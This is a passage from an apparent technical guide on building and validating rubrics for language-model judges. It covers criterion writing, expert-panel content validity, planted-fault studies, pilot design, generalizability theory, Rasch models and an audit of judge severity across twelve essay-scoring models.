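Var(q) = w₁²Var(x₁) + w₂²Var(x₂) + 2w₁w₂Cov(x₁, x₂) + Var(r)

Suppose a rubric has two uncorrelated yes-or-no criteria with equal weights. Half of the responses meet the first, so its variance is 0.25, and 98% meet the second, so its variance is about 0.02. The first criterion then accounts for 93% of the variance in the weighted sum, and the ranking of responses depends almost entirely on it despite the equal weights.

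Edwards has two further objections. Researchers who estimate the weights from data need an outcome to predict, and a different outcome can change the weights and therefore the meaning of the construct. The formative equation also has no error term for the individual items, so it assumes they are measured without error. That is a poor assumption for a judge, since judges make mistakes on single criteria, as the CHARM-100 results showed. Edwards recommends models with reflective items instead. In a judge rubric, this could mean writing several criteria for each part of the quality being measured and reporting the parts separately.

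Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, reply that such critics confuse two types of item. Causal indicators influence a quality that exists apart from them, and the remainder r stands for that quality's other causes. Composite indicators are the ingredients of a weighted sum with no remainder, and they need not have anything in common. In an example with 483 survey respondents, Bollen and Bauldry treat recent illness and hospital stays as causes of how healthy people feel. They also include two signs of that feeling, people's ratings of their own health and their satisfaction with it, which give the construct a meaning beyond a list of illnesses.

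Most judge checklists are composites in this sense. The total is fully determined by the criteria and their fixed weights, so it is an index of what the author chose to count. Unstable weights aren't a problem when physicians set the weights themselves, but Edwards's objection about meaning still applies. A developer who wants to call the total a measure of good medical advice needs separate evidence of that quality, such as overall ratings from physicians who have not seen the checklist. Overall ratings from the same judge would be weaker evidence because of the halo effect.

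Sometimes the items' meaning doesn't settle which model is right. *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant* (2026) examines an index that researchers calculate by counting words in six categories. The data could not show whether the categories were signs of one attribute or components of an index. The study fitted reflective models anyway, to test whether the index's total means the same thing across firms, sectors and years, as its users already assumed. A leaderboard that reports one rubric score across many topics relies on a similar assumption.

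### Comparing responses, prompts or models

Correlations between criteria also depend on what the developer is comparing. Suppose a judge uses a 1-to-5 scale to score four responses from each of three models on accuracy and clarity. Each cell gives the accuracy score first and the clarity score second.

| Model | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
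| A | 1, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| B | 2, 2 | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| C | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 4, 4 |

Accuracy and clarity have a correlation of 1 across the three model averages and 0 among responses from the same model. Pooling all 12 responses gives a correlation of 0.4, which describes neither relationship.

One criterion would be enough to rank the models, since both give the same order. A developer choosing the best response from model A needs both, because responses 3 and 4 are equally accurate and differ only in clarity. A developer who looked only at the averages might remove clarity as redundant and make the rubric worse at comparing individual responses.

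The ecological fallacy is applying a relationship between groups to individuals. Jackson finds it in the history of the Apgar score. Apgar used group averages to compare medical techniques. After caesarean births, for example, babies averaged 8.0 when their mothers had spinal anaesthesia and 5.0 when they had general anaesthesia. Others later used the score to predict the development of individual children. By 2015, American professional bodies for obstetrics and paediatrics were warning against using it to predict neurological problems in an individual child.

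Prompts can create misleading correlations in the same way. A hard question may lower the scores on every criterion, so the criteria correlate across prompts even if they are unrelated among responses to the same prompt. This matters for training because many methods compare several responses to one prompt. A developer can remove the effect by collecting several responses per prompt and subtracting each prompt's average from the scores before calculating correlations. Subtracting each model's average in the table above similarly reduces the pooled correlation from 0.4 to 0.

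The pilot data have to match the rubric's intended use. When the goal is to compare models, for example, the sample size is the number of models, so thousands of responses from five models provide only five points for a correlation between model averages.

### The missing table in prompt-specific rubrics

These calculations need responses scored on a common set of criteria, which prompt-specific rubrics don't provide. A single table for the three research agents that Rao and Callison-Burch scored on ResearcherBench would have 195 rows, one per response, and 931 columns, one per criterion. Only 2,793 of the 181,545 cells (about 1.5%) would contain a verdict.

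Estimating the missing cells statistically would make no sense, because a criterion about one question usually has no meaning for the answer to another. Two criteria from different questions never apply to the same response, so their correlation can't be calculated. This rules out internal consistency and factor analysis for the benchmark as a whole. It also prevents a fair comparison of how hard criteria from different questions are, since a low pass rate may come from a difficult question.

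A developer can still build a separate table for each prompt by collecting more responses. With 30 responses to each ResearcherBench question, the judge would give 27,930 verdicts. These would cost about $17 at the price of Rao and Callison-Burch's chemistry run, but research reports are longer than chemistry answers, and generating them also costs money. Each table's statistics would apply only to its own prompt, so collecting the extra responses makes most sense for prompts that developers will use repeatedly. Some researchers try to avoid collecting them by estimating a criterion's properties from its text.

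A developer can still put total scores in one table, with a row for each model and a column for each prompt. Each prompt then acts as a single item, and the developer can check whether different prompts rank the models in the same order. This check needs far more than three models, and it can identify an unusual prompt but not the criterion responsible.

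## Checking the criteria before any response is scored

A prompt-specific rubric is rarely applied to enough responses to calculate item statistics, so a careful reading may be the only test of its criteria. Careful reading also helps with reusable rubrics, because a developer who catches a vague criterion early doesn't pay to run a judge model on hundreds of responses with it.

### Drafting a surplus

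In *A Practical Guide to Instrument Development and Score Validation*, Kalkbrenner (2021) recommends writing three to four times as many questions as the final scale will hold, because expert review and later testing usually remove some. This is well above Boateng and colleagues' minimum. A shop that wants eight criteria for judging its returns chatbot would draft 24 to 32.

A blueprint keeps the surplus from being concentrated on one part of the construct. It divides the construct into parts and gives the more important parts more questions. In Kalkbrenner's example of a health questionnaire, 30 of the 80 planned questions cover stress management and 12 cover avoiding toxins. The shop might assign half of its drafts to stating the policy correctly, a quarter to answering the customer's question and a quarter to giving the next step. A blueprint matters even more when a model writes the drafts,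 because a model can keep adding criteria and still miss a central requirement, as RRD did with the sales email.

### Repairing a bad criterion

A usable criterion asks about one behaviour that a judge can observe in the response. It has a clear scope, and it states what earns a high score and what earns a low one. Suppose the shop's first draft includes this criterion, worth 10 points:

*The response handles the return accurately and professionally, and the customer would be satisfied.*

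1. **One behaviour.** A response can be accurate and rude, so accuracy and professionalism need separate verdicts. The shop's definition excludes friendliness, so professionalism can go. That leaves: *The response handles the return accurately, and the customer would be satisfied.*
2. **Observable in the response.** The judge sees the text but not the customer's reaction. *The response describes the returns policy accurately.*
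3. **Clear scope.** A policy covers periods, receipts, refunds and fees, and two judges could check different parts. *The return period in the response matches the policy.*
4. **Conditions for each verdict.** A response might say that the return period has ended without saying how long it was. The final version settles such cases:
   - MET: the response gives the return period or says whether it has ended, and everything it says about the period agrees with the policy.
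   - UNMET: something it says about the period conflicts with the policy, or it doesn't mention the period.
   - CANNOT_ASSESS: the policy in the prompt gives no period for this product.

The resulting criterion refers to "the policy" rather than "30 days", so it works for every product. A criterion that required the exact words "30 days" would be easier to apply, but a response that correctly gave the last date for a return would fail it.

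Each level of a graded criterion needs its own condition. For a criterion about the customer's next step, a response might get 2 if it names a step and everything she needs for it, 1 if it names a step but leaves out something she needs, and 0 if it names no step or one that the policy rules out.

People who write questions often miss the first fault because the two halves of a question seem to belong together. Howard (2018), in *Scale Pretesting*, describes interviews in which people think aloud as they answer draft questions. In his example, someone reads a statement about being organised and hard-working, decides that only the first half is true, and marks "strongly disagree", so the answer doesn't show that they consider themselves organised.

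Combining several requirements in one criterion has a similar effect on scores. Suppose a 9-point criterion asks for at least one of three warning signs, and a response names one. The response earns all 9 points, but it would earn 3 if each sign had its own 3-point criterion. If the combined criterion instead asks for all three signs and the response names two, it earns 0 points, but it would earn 6 with separate criteria.

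Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured this effect on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark with 1,135 physician-written criteria. They split the bundled criteria and had the same judges regrade the same responses. In the affected conversations, splitting "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 percentage points, and splitting "all of" criteria raised them by about 19. The ranking of six models under a common judge didn't change. They acknowledge that these shifts don't make the split version more correct. If one warning sign is enough to send a patient to hospital, "at least one" may be what the physician meant. The rubric's author has to decide whether partial success deserves partial credit.

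### Asking experts which criteria belong

In 1975, Lawshe proposed the content validity ratio (CVR), which turns a panel's opinion of one question into a number. Each expert calls the question essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If *n* of the *N* experts call it essential, then

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

With five experts, four votes give (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6, and two votes give (2 − 2.5) / 2.5 = −0.2. A unanimous vote gives 1, and an even split gives 0.

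Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, show that a ratio of 0.6 from a panel of five could easily be luck. If each expert voted by tossing a coin, at least four of the five would say "essential" 19% of the time. Panels of five, six or seven, the sizes Boateng and colleagues describe as typical, have to be unanimous to bring that probability below the usual 5% limit.

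Requiring a unanimous vote creates the opposite problem, because a small panel will then reject many good criteria. The last column of the table shows how often a criterion would pass if 80% of all experts considered it essential and the panel members voted independently.

| Experts | Votes needed | CVR needed | Chance that the criterion passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 33% |
| 7 | 7 | 1.00 | 21% |
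| 10 | 9 | 0.80 | 38% |
| 20 | 15 | 0.50 | 80% |

The threshold also depends on what "luck" means. If experts chose at random among Lawshe's three answers instead of tossing a coin, four or more of five would say "essential" only 4.5% of the time, so a ratio of 0.6 would pass. *Validity evidence based on test content* (Sireci and Faulkner-Bond, 2014) recommends at least ten experts. It also cites a looser rule that a question fits its target if seven of ten experts agree, which would happen 17% of the time with coin tosses. With five experts, a developer learns more from asking the dissenter for a reason than from applying a cut-off.

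A criterion can be essential and still belong to a different part of the rubric from the one its author intended. *Item-objective congruence* checks for this. Each expert rates the criterion against every part of the construct: +1 if it measures that part, 0 if the expert is unsure, and −1 if it doesn't. Laosinchai, in *Adapting the Index of Item-Objective Congruence to Items with Multiple Objectives*, reduces the original formula to

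index = (average rating on the intended part − average rating on the other parts) / 2

Suppose the shop drafts "the response explains why the customer can't return the item" as a criterion for a correct account of the policy. Five experts give these ratings:

| Part of the construct | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct account of the policy (intended) | +1, +1, +1, +1, 0 | 0.8 |
| Answer to the customer's question | +1, +1, 0, 0, −1 | 0.2 |
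| Next step | −1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1.0 |

The other two parts average −0.4, so the index is (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6. The index doesn't show that two experts think the criterion also measures whether the response answers the question, so the separate averages are worth reading too. A single rating also affects the index more in a smaller panel. If one of the five experts changed a rating on the intended part from +1 to −1, the index would drop by 0.2, compared with 0.1 in a panel of ten.

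Laosinchai criticises the common practice of asking experts to rate a question only against its intended objective, because they can't choose an objective that fits better. Howard makes a similar case for sorting tasks, in which people see definitions of several constructs and assign each question to the one it fits best. A question that fits two constructs equally well gets about half the votes for each, but it could still be rated highly if people judged only how well it fits the intended construct.

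Experts also need to look for what the draft leaves out. Both indices measure only the criteria in the draft, so a rubric for medical advice could get perfect ratings without mentioning emergency transport. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond distinguish the relevance of each question from how well the whole set represents the subject. To check representation, reviewers should compare the draft with the blueprint and list what is missing. Reviewers who had no part in writing the questions, as Kalkbrenner advises, will find more gaps.

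### Planting faults in good rubrics

In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged good rubrics to test whether ratings like these expose bad criteria. The researchers, most of them at the data company Snorkel AI, first drew up a list of common faults. Three experts criticised 85 existing rubrics over four rounds, and GPT-5.2 proposed categories that the experts revised. The current list has nine faults. Most of the examples below come from the study.

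| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | A summary must be "clear and sufficiently detailed" | List what it has to include |
| Ungrounded verification | The totals for 30 invoices must be correct, but the rubric doesn't give them | Supply the totals |
| Non-atomic | One 10-point criterion covers clarity, accuracy, completeness, concision and engagement | Score each one separately |
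| Missing criteria | The user wants a 200-word email with a subject line; the rubric covers only tone and grammar | Add the length and subject line |
| Rigid | Code must use one particular library when others would work | Accept any method that works |
| Redundant | Separate points for "clear writing", "clarity of prose" and ease of understanding | Keep one |
| Hackable | Points for ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not | Require distinct, relevant points |
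| Misaligned | A haiku must cite five academic sources | Remove the criterion |
| Miscalibrated weighting | In a decision memo, the filename earns 5 points and the recommendation 1 | Move points to the recommendation |

Related criteria aren't always redundant. Code has to compile before it can pass its tests, for example, but the two criteria still provide different information. Qi and colleagues suggest imagining the rubric without one of the criteria. If only the allocation of points would change, that criterion is redundant. Some redundancy shows up only in the scores.

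The experiment started with 60 expert-written rubrics for tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line tasks. The researchers made 720 damaged versions. They deleted some criteria and had a model rewrite, merge or duplicate others, affecting roughly a quarter, half or three-quarters of a rubric at a time. They then compared four families of signals before and after the damage:

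- **Content validity:** the average CVR from a panel of five "experts", all played by GPT-5.5.
- **Domain mapping:** how much of the rubric is core to the task, and how much is adjacent, background, general or irrelevant.
- **Cross-lens ratings:** how relevant the criteria are, whether they overlap, and how well they represent the task.
- **Weighting:** whether the points match the importance of the criteria.

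Hackable, rigid and misaligned criteria sharply lowered the average CVR. It fell further as more criteria were damaged, by about 0.16 for each additional tenth that became hackable. Developers rarely have a clean original for comparison, but CVR still helped distinguish damaged rubrics from clean ones without it. A rubric with hackable criteria had a lower CVR than a randomly chosen clean rubric about 87% of the time, compared with about 85% for rigid criteria and 82% for misaligned criteria.

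Other faults barely changed the CVR. When criteria were deleted, the remaining ones still rated well, which confirms that rating existing criteria can't show that one is missing. Ungrounded criteria were the hardest to detect because they lowered relevance only slightly, and damaging more of the rubric didn't make the drop clearer.

When the researchers combined pairs of criteria into single pass-or-fail statements, the rubrics' weighted relevance went up, and it rose further as they merged more. Raters probably judge a merged criterion by its more relevant half. If four criteria have relevance ratings of 5, 5, 2 and 2, the average is 3.5. Pairing each 5 with a 2 could raise the average to 5, even though the rubric's requirements are the same. Qi and colleagues warn that this affects any quality measure based on average relevance per criterion. An automated system that optimises such a measure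 could learn to merge criteria.

A classifier that used the signals named the planted fault 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a model that only read the rubric. The comparison favours the classifier because it saw how each signal had changed from the clean original. The change in length alone gives strong clues to three of the eight faults in the test, since duplicating criteria added an average of 7.3 criteria per rubric, deleting them removed 7.3, and merging them removed 3.9. The other model saw only the damaged rubric and could also answer that nothing was wrong. A developer with a new draft likewise has no clean original and does not know whether the draft has a fault, so the 75.0% overstates how well the classifier would work in practice.

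### Checking the weights

Good criteria with bad weights can still give a high score to a response that fails the task. Qi and colleagues measure this with *failure score retention*, the share of the points that a response keeps if it fails one criterion and meets all the others:

retention = 1 − (weight of the failed criterion / total weight)

In the headphones example, the correct return period was worth half of the points, so retention was 50%. If the author had given 5 points to the next step, 3 to answering the question and 2 to the return period, the same reply would have kept (5 + 3) / 10 = 80%. In the full version of the memo example, three minor criteria are worth 5 points each and the recommendation is worth 1, so a memo without the right recommendation keeps 15/16 of the points, or 94%.

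The calculation takes seconds and needs no responses. If retention for a core criterion is above the pass mark, a response can pass without meeting that criterion. Long rubrics are especially prone to this problem. With 20 equally weighted criteria, retention is 95% for each.

A developer still has to decide which criteria are core. When Qi and colleagues planted weighting faults, they counted a criterion as core if its CVR was above zero, which takes at least three votes out of five. They also compared the panel's ratings with the rubrics' existing weights and found that the two conflicted in 10 of 48 rubrics. A five-member panel can produce only six different ratios, so it can rank 15 criteria only coarsely. It can still identify rubrics that give the most weight to criteria that most panel members consider unnecessary.

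### Experts played by a model

The study's main weakness is that a language model simulates its experts. For each task, a model reads the instructions and invents five roles, each with a one-line description. For a review of how paramedics handled heart attacks, the roles are a medical director, a senior paramedic, a cardiologist, a compliance officer and a documentation auditor. GPT-5.5 then plays all five with otherwise identical prompts. The roles may produce different opinions, but they draw on the same knowledge and can share the same mistakes. Lawshe's test assumes that experts vote independently. If votes were random, five independent experts would all call a criterion essential 3% of the time, while five roles that always voted alike would do so half of the time.

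This matters less for the planted faults because the researchers know which criteria they damaged. They also repeated the ratings for three faults with Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The drops in CVR, in standard deviations, were similar:

| Fault | GPT-5.5 personas | Other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable | 2.83 | 2.51 |
| Rigid | 2.04 | 1.89 |
| Misaligned | 1.85 | 2.24 |

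The effect is therefore not specific to GPT-5.5. But the second panel had no human members either, so it can't show whether real cardiologists would vote the way the simulated one does.

The weakness is more serious for the finding about weights, because nobody planted a known error there. Human experts wrote those rubrics and GPT-5.5 disagreed with them in 10 cases, but either the experts or the model could be right.

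The study used human data to check its list of faults, but not its simulated panel. Three people independently labelled rubrics using an earlier version of the list, which had eight faults, and their average kappa was 0.64. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge was also more likely to disagree with human preferences when its rubric had more faults, but the correlation was only 0.16.

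That earlier version also compared GPT-5.2's diagnoses with human labels on 50 rubrics, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed faults and false alarms. The model scored 0.86 on subjective language, but this fault was present in 53% of human-written rubrics and 87% of generated ones, so calling every rubric subjective would score 0.82 on an equal mix of the two. The model scored 0 on hackable rubrics, although hackability was the easiest fault to detect when the researchers later planted it. The zero is a rough estimate because few of the rubrics were hackable. The planted versions were also blatant, with criteria that reward keywords, headings or length, and real ones may be subtler.

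Models also disagree with each other about real rubrics. Dixit and Hosseini had five models check the criteria in HealthBench Professional for the eight faults described earlier. Average kappa between pairs of models was only 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the fault, and the models called 11% to 30% of the criteria non-atomic. When models graded responses on that benchmark, they agreed closely about which criteria a response met, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88, so judges can apply a criterion consistently even when they disagree about whether it is a good one.

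A safer use of models is to add their reviews to those of human experts. *Development and Validation of a Faculty Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Competency (FALCON-AI)* (2026) did this for a 43-question survey of university teachers. Four experts rated the questions for clarity, relevance and necessity, and a model added its own ratings and comments. The researchers showed the experts the questions only during live interviews, partly to discourage them from using AI to write their feedback.

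## Collecting pilot scores and measuring their reliability

A pilot applies the draft criteria to a sample of responses and records every verdict. Before using these verdicts to select criteria, a developer needs to know how much of the variation in scores comes from the responses and how much comes from the judge, the run or the prompt wording. The pilot can only be used to estimate this if it varies the responses, judges, runs and prompt wordings.

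### Planning the pilot

The responses should cover the same range of quality as those the rubric will later be used to score. Boateng and colleagues relay advice to test a clinical scale early on patients rather than on the general public. For the shop, this means using real replies from the chatbots it wants to compare. If nearly all of those are good, the shop can add replies from weaker models or replies with deliberate errors, so that some replies fail each criterion. It should label the added replies and also calculate reliability without them, because a wider range of quality raises most reliability coefficients.

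Guidance on sample size comes from research with people. Boateng and colleagues cite Comrey and Lee, who grade a sample of 100 respondents as poor, 200 as fair, 300 as good and 500 as very good. They also cite a simulation study that recommended 300 to 450 respondents, and replicating the study if the sample is below 300. The rule of ten respondents per survey question gives 240 responses for 24 draft criteria, so 300 would be a reasonable target. However, responses to the same prompt resemble each other, so 300 responses to 15 prompts contain less information than 300 responses to 100 prompts. Three replies to each of 100 customer questions would give the shop variety and still let it subtract each question's average.

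Repeated runs show how much a judge's scores vary by chance. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used two judges to score answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. The intraclass correlation, the share of variance in single scores that comes from real differences among the answers, was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Many judges repeat their scores almost exactly at temperature 0, the setting that minimises randomness, but even perfect repetition does not show whether the scores would change under an equally good prompt.

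*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) therefore proposes giving the judge several wordings of the scoring instruction while keeping the criteria and responses unchanged. Three wordings are too few to measure the effect precisely. In Zhu's simulation with three wordings and 210 responses, the variance due to wording was about 0.18, and estimates of it from single studies had a standard deviation that was also 0.18. Nine wordings would roughly halve that uncertainty. Similarly, three judges can reveal a large difference in strictness but give a poor estimate of how much judges vary in general.

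The pilot should also test whether the judge's verdicts change when it sees one criterion at a time instead of the whole rubric. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the two on HealthBench. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 89% of criteria, but only 36% of conversations had identical verdicts on every criterion. Repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time, so chance explains little of the difference. The order of the criteria also matters when the judge sees the whole rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) rearranged the criteria and found a significant effect on scores in 58 of 60 tests.

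Scoring criteria in separate calls and scoring them in one joint call can produce different verdicts without either method being less accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared both methods with human labels, using three judges on nine sets of responses. Accuracy differed significantly in four of the 27 comparisons, and each method was more accurate in two of them. Separate calls took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. They are the better default for a pilot because a joint call can increase halo. If the finished rubric will run in joint calls, the developer should test those too.

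Finally, people need to label some of the responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls such labels essential because they let a developer correct the judge's bias. Suppose they show that a judge accepts every response that meets a criterion and 10% of those that don't. If it accepts 55% of all responses, then 50% actually meet the criterion, since 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.55. This correction assumes that the labelled responses are typical. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises developers to choose them at random and to tune the judge on different data.

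For the shop, the whole pilot might look like this:

| Part | Responses | Judges | Verdicts on 24 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run, separate calls | 300 | 3 | 21,600 |
| Two more runs | 100 | 3 | 14,400 |
| Eight more wordings | 50 | 3 | 28,800 |
| Joint calls | 100 | 3 | 7,200 |
| Gold labels | 100, chosen at random | People | 2,400 |

At the price of Rao and Callison-Burch's chemistry run, the 72,000 judge verdicts would cost about $45. The human labels would cost far more.

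### Splitting the variance

The classical model in the first section puts everything that is not the true score into a single error term. Generalizability theory splits that term into parts, as Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) explain in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, with separate variances for sources such as raters, questions and occasions. Suppose two judges score four responses out of 10:

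| Response | Judge A | Judge B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 5 |

An analysis of variance divides the squared deviations from the overall average of 5, which add up to 56:

1. The response averages account for 2 × (3² + 0² + 0² + 3²) = 36. Dividing by 3, one less than the number of responses, gives a mean square of 12.
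2. The judge averages account for 4 × (1² + 1²) = 8. Dividing by 1 gives 8.
3. The remaining 12, divided by 3, gives 4. This is the residual variance.
4. The mean squares for responses and judges also contain residual variance, so it has to come out. The variance is (12 − 4) / 2 = 4 for responses and (8 − 4) / 4 = 1 for judges.

The judge variance of 1 reflects *severity*, a judge's tendency to score lower than others on the same responses. Severity doesn't affect how one judge ranks the responses, so the reliability of a ranking is 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.50. Reliability is lower for deciding whether a response reaches a fixed pass mark, at 4 / (4 + 1 + 4) = 0.44, because a judge's severity can change the result. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) calls these relative and absolute reliability, and calculates both for scores averaged over several models and prompts.

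The residual of 4 mixes chance variation between runs with lasting disagreements, such as the one over response 2. Running the judges again would separate the two. If chance accounts for 1 and disagreement for 3, averaging ten runs of one judge gives a relative reliability of 4 / (4 + 3 + 0.1) = 0.56. Averaging one run from each of four judges gives 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80.

Scores on separate criteria add more sources. With c criteria, j judges and n runs, the error variance in a ranking is

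V(RC)/c + V(RJ)/j + V(RCJ)/(cj) + V(run)/(cjn)

V(RC) is large if different responses meet different criteria, V(RJ) if judges disagree about whole responses, and V(RCJ) if they disagree about particular criteria in particular responses. Suppose V(RC) is 0.080, V(RJ) is 0.004, V(RCJ) is 0.040, the variance among responses is 0.020, and the variance among runs is 0.024.

| Design | Reliability, criteria as a sample | Reliability, criteria fixed |
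|---|---|---|
| 8 criteria, 1 judge, 1 run | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| 8 criteria, 1 judge, 5 runs | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| 8 criteria, 4 judges, 1 run | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| 16 criteria, 1 judge, 1 run | 0.61 | 0.76 |

The middle column measures whether the ranking would stay the same with a different set of criteria for the same quality. This suits reflective criteria, which are interchangeable. In a formative checklist, the criteria define the quality, so the differences they pick up are part of the true score. The last column therefore counts V(RC)/c as true variance instead of error. In the first row, this changes the ratio from 0.020 / 0.042 to 0.030 / 0.042.

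Scoring more responses reduces the effect of most of these errors on a benchmark average, but it does not reduce the effect of severity, because a strict judge lowers every score. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that differences in severity accounted for more than 94% of the variance in average scores on MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, under its default set-up.

### Many-facet Rasch models

A many-facet Rasch model estimates response quality, judge severity and criterion difficulty on one scale. Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, give its basic form:

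ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = quality − difficulty − severity − thresholdₖ

Pₖ is the probability of a score at level k, and the threshold measures how hard it is to move up to that level from the one below. If a yes-or-no criterion has difficulty 0.2 and threshold 0, and a response has quality 1.0, a lenient judge with severity −0.5 has log-odds of 1.3, or a 79% chance, of accepting the response. A strict judge with severity 0.5 has log-odds of 0.3, or a 57% chance.

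Averaging scores treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, while this model estimates the size of each step. It can also compare judges who scored different responses, as long as enough shared responses link the judges. Its estimates are only useful if the model fits the data, and even a precise estimate may differ from human opinion. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted the model to ratings of 1,600 summaries by 17 judges. The model separated the summaries with a reliability of 0.95, but its quality estimates had a correlation of only 0.37 with estimates from human ratings.

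### An audit of twelve essay judges

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, applied these methods to 2,377 student essays. Sunkavalli preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. Twelve models from four providers scored 977 Brazilian essays on five competencies, with total scores from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 American essays. Each judge scored every essay three times. The study used 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

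The judges differed widely in severity. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the Brazilian essays 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it, a spread of 219 points. The reference is weak because it came from essay-correction websites that didn't record who marked each essay, but the spread between judges doesn't depend on it. Two trained raters scored each American essay. Their averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages differed by 15 to 33%.

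The judges' correlations with the human scores didn't reflect these differences. All twelve were between 0.47 and 0.56, because a correlation doesn't change if a judge takes 200 points off every essay. The correlations were also modest, with squared values between 0.22 and 0.31. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* advises developers to improve a judge or discard its scores if the squared correlation with human labels is below 0.2.

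The essays accounted for 56.7% of the variance in the Brazilian scores, severity for 16.7%, disagreements between judges about particular essays for 14.3%, and repeated runs for 7.8%. The rest came from the essay prompts. The same data therefore support very different reliabilities:

| Use of one score | Variance counted as error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the same judge's next score | Runs | 0.88 |
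| Ranking essays on one prompt with any judge | Runs and disagreements | 0.72 |
| Comparing an essay with a pass mark, using any judge | Runs, disagreements and severity | 0.59 |

Averaging any number of runs of one judge would raise the middle figure to at most 0.80, while averaging three judges would raise it to 0.88. Sunkavalli had set the temperature to 0.7, which also caused much of the variation between runs. Repeating a run made a score more stable but no closer to the human one. The best judge came closer to the human scores than the two trained raters came to each other on only one of the four sets of American essays.

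Severity also changed when providers released new versions. Positive numbers in the table mean that the newer model was more lenient.

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

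All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and a family could become more lenient in one release and stricter in the next. Agreement with human scores also clearly changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had expected only severity to change. Only eleven models scored the American essays because Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the study.

A developer can correct much of the severity with a small set of human-scored essays. Estimating each judge's average error from 30 of these essays and subtracting it from the judge's other scores reduced the typical error from 191 points to 162, and using 100 essays reduced it to 160. At a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human scores but failed on Nova Lite's uncorrected scores. Correction with 100 essays cut this to 10%, but another 16% then passed despite failing on the human scores. A single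 correction can't fix every score, because some judges scored weak essays too high and strong ones too low. This pattern appeared in two of the four sets of American essays, where a second rater made a proper check possible.

When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric, the judges' order from lenient to strict changed more in English than in Portuguese. The rank correlation between the orders before and after paraphrasing was 0.56 in English and 0.89 in Portuguese. A correction for severity estimated with one rubric may therefore fail with another. Sunkavalli found no effect of severity on which judges agreed best with people, but the test could have detected only large changes.

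The median judge had less halo than the human raters when both scored the same traits, which reversed the result of Sunkavalli's planned comparison. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation among a rater's scores on different competencies after a Rasch model had accounted for essay quality. In the planned comparison, judges averaged 0.26 on Brazilian essays and trained raters averaged 0.15 on American ones. Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same traits as the human raters on two sets of American essays. The median judge had a halo of 0.19 on one set, where the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47, and 0.37 on the other, where they had 0.53 and 0.59.

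The ratings hadn't changed, but the human figures rose because the second analysis fitted humans and judges together. Halo figures therefore can't be compared across studies that use different models or essays. The second analysis is the fairer test, but Sunkavalli ran it after seeing the first result and considers the question open.

There is better evidence that scoring each competency in a separate call reduces halo. When six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 of the Brazilian essays this way, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six judges. This comparison wasn't preregistered either, but it kept the judges and essays the same.

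### Four reliability coefficients

Researchers often summarise a pilot with one of four coefficients. In the formulas, K is the number of criteria and s² is the variance of the total scores.

| Coefficient | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/s²) | Do yes-or-no criteria rank responses consistently? |
| Cronbach's alpha | K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σsᵢ²/s²) | Do criteria of any format rank responses consistently? |
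| McDonald's omega | (Σλᵢ)² / ((Σλᵢ)² + Σψᵢ) | How much of the variance in total scores comes from one shared factor? |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ | How far do judges agree on a score, beyond chance? |

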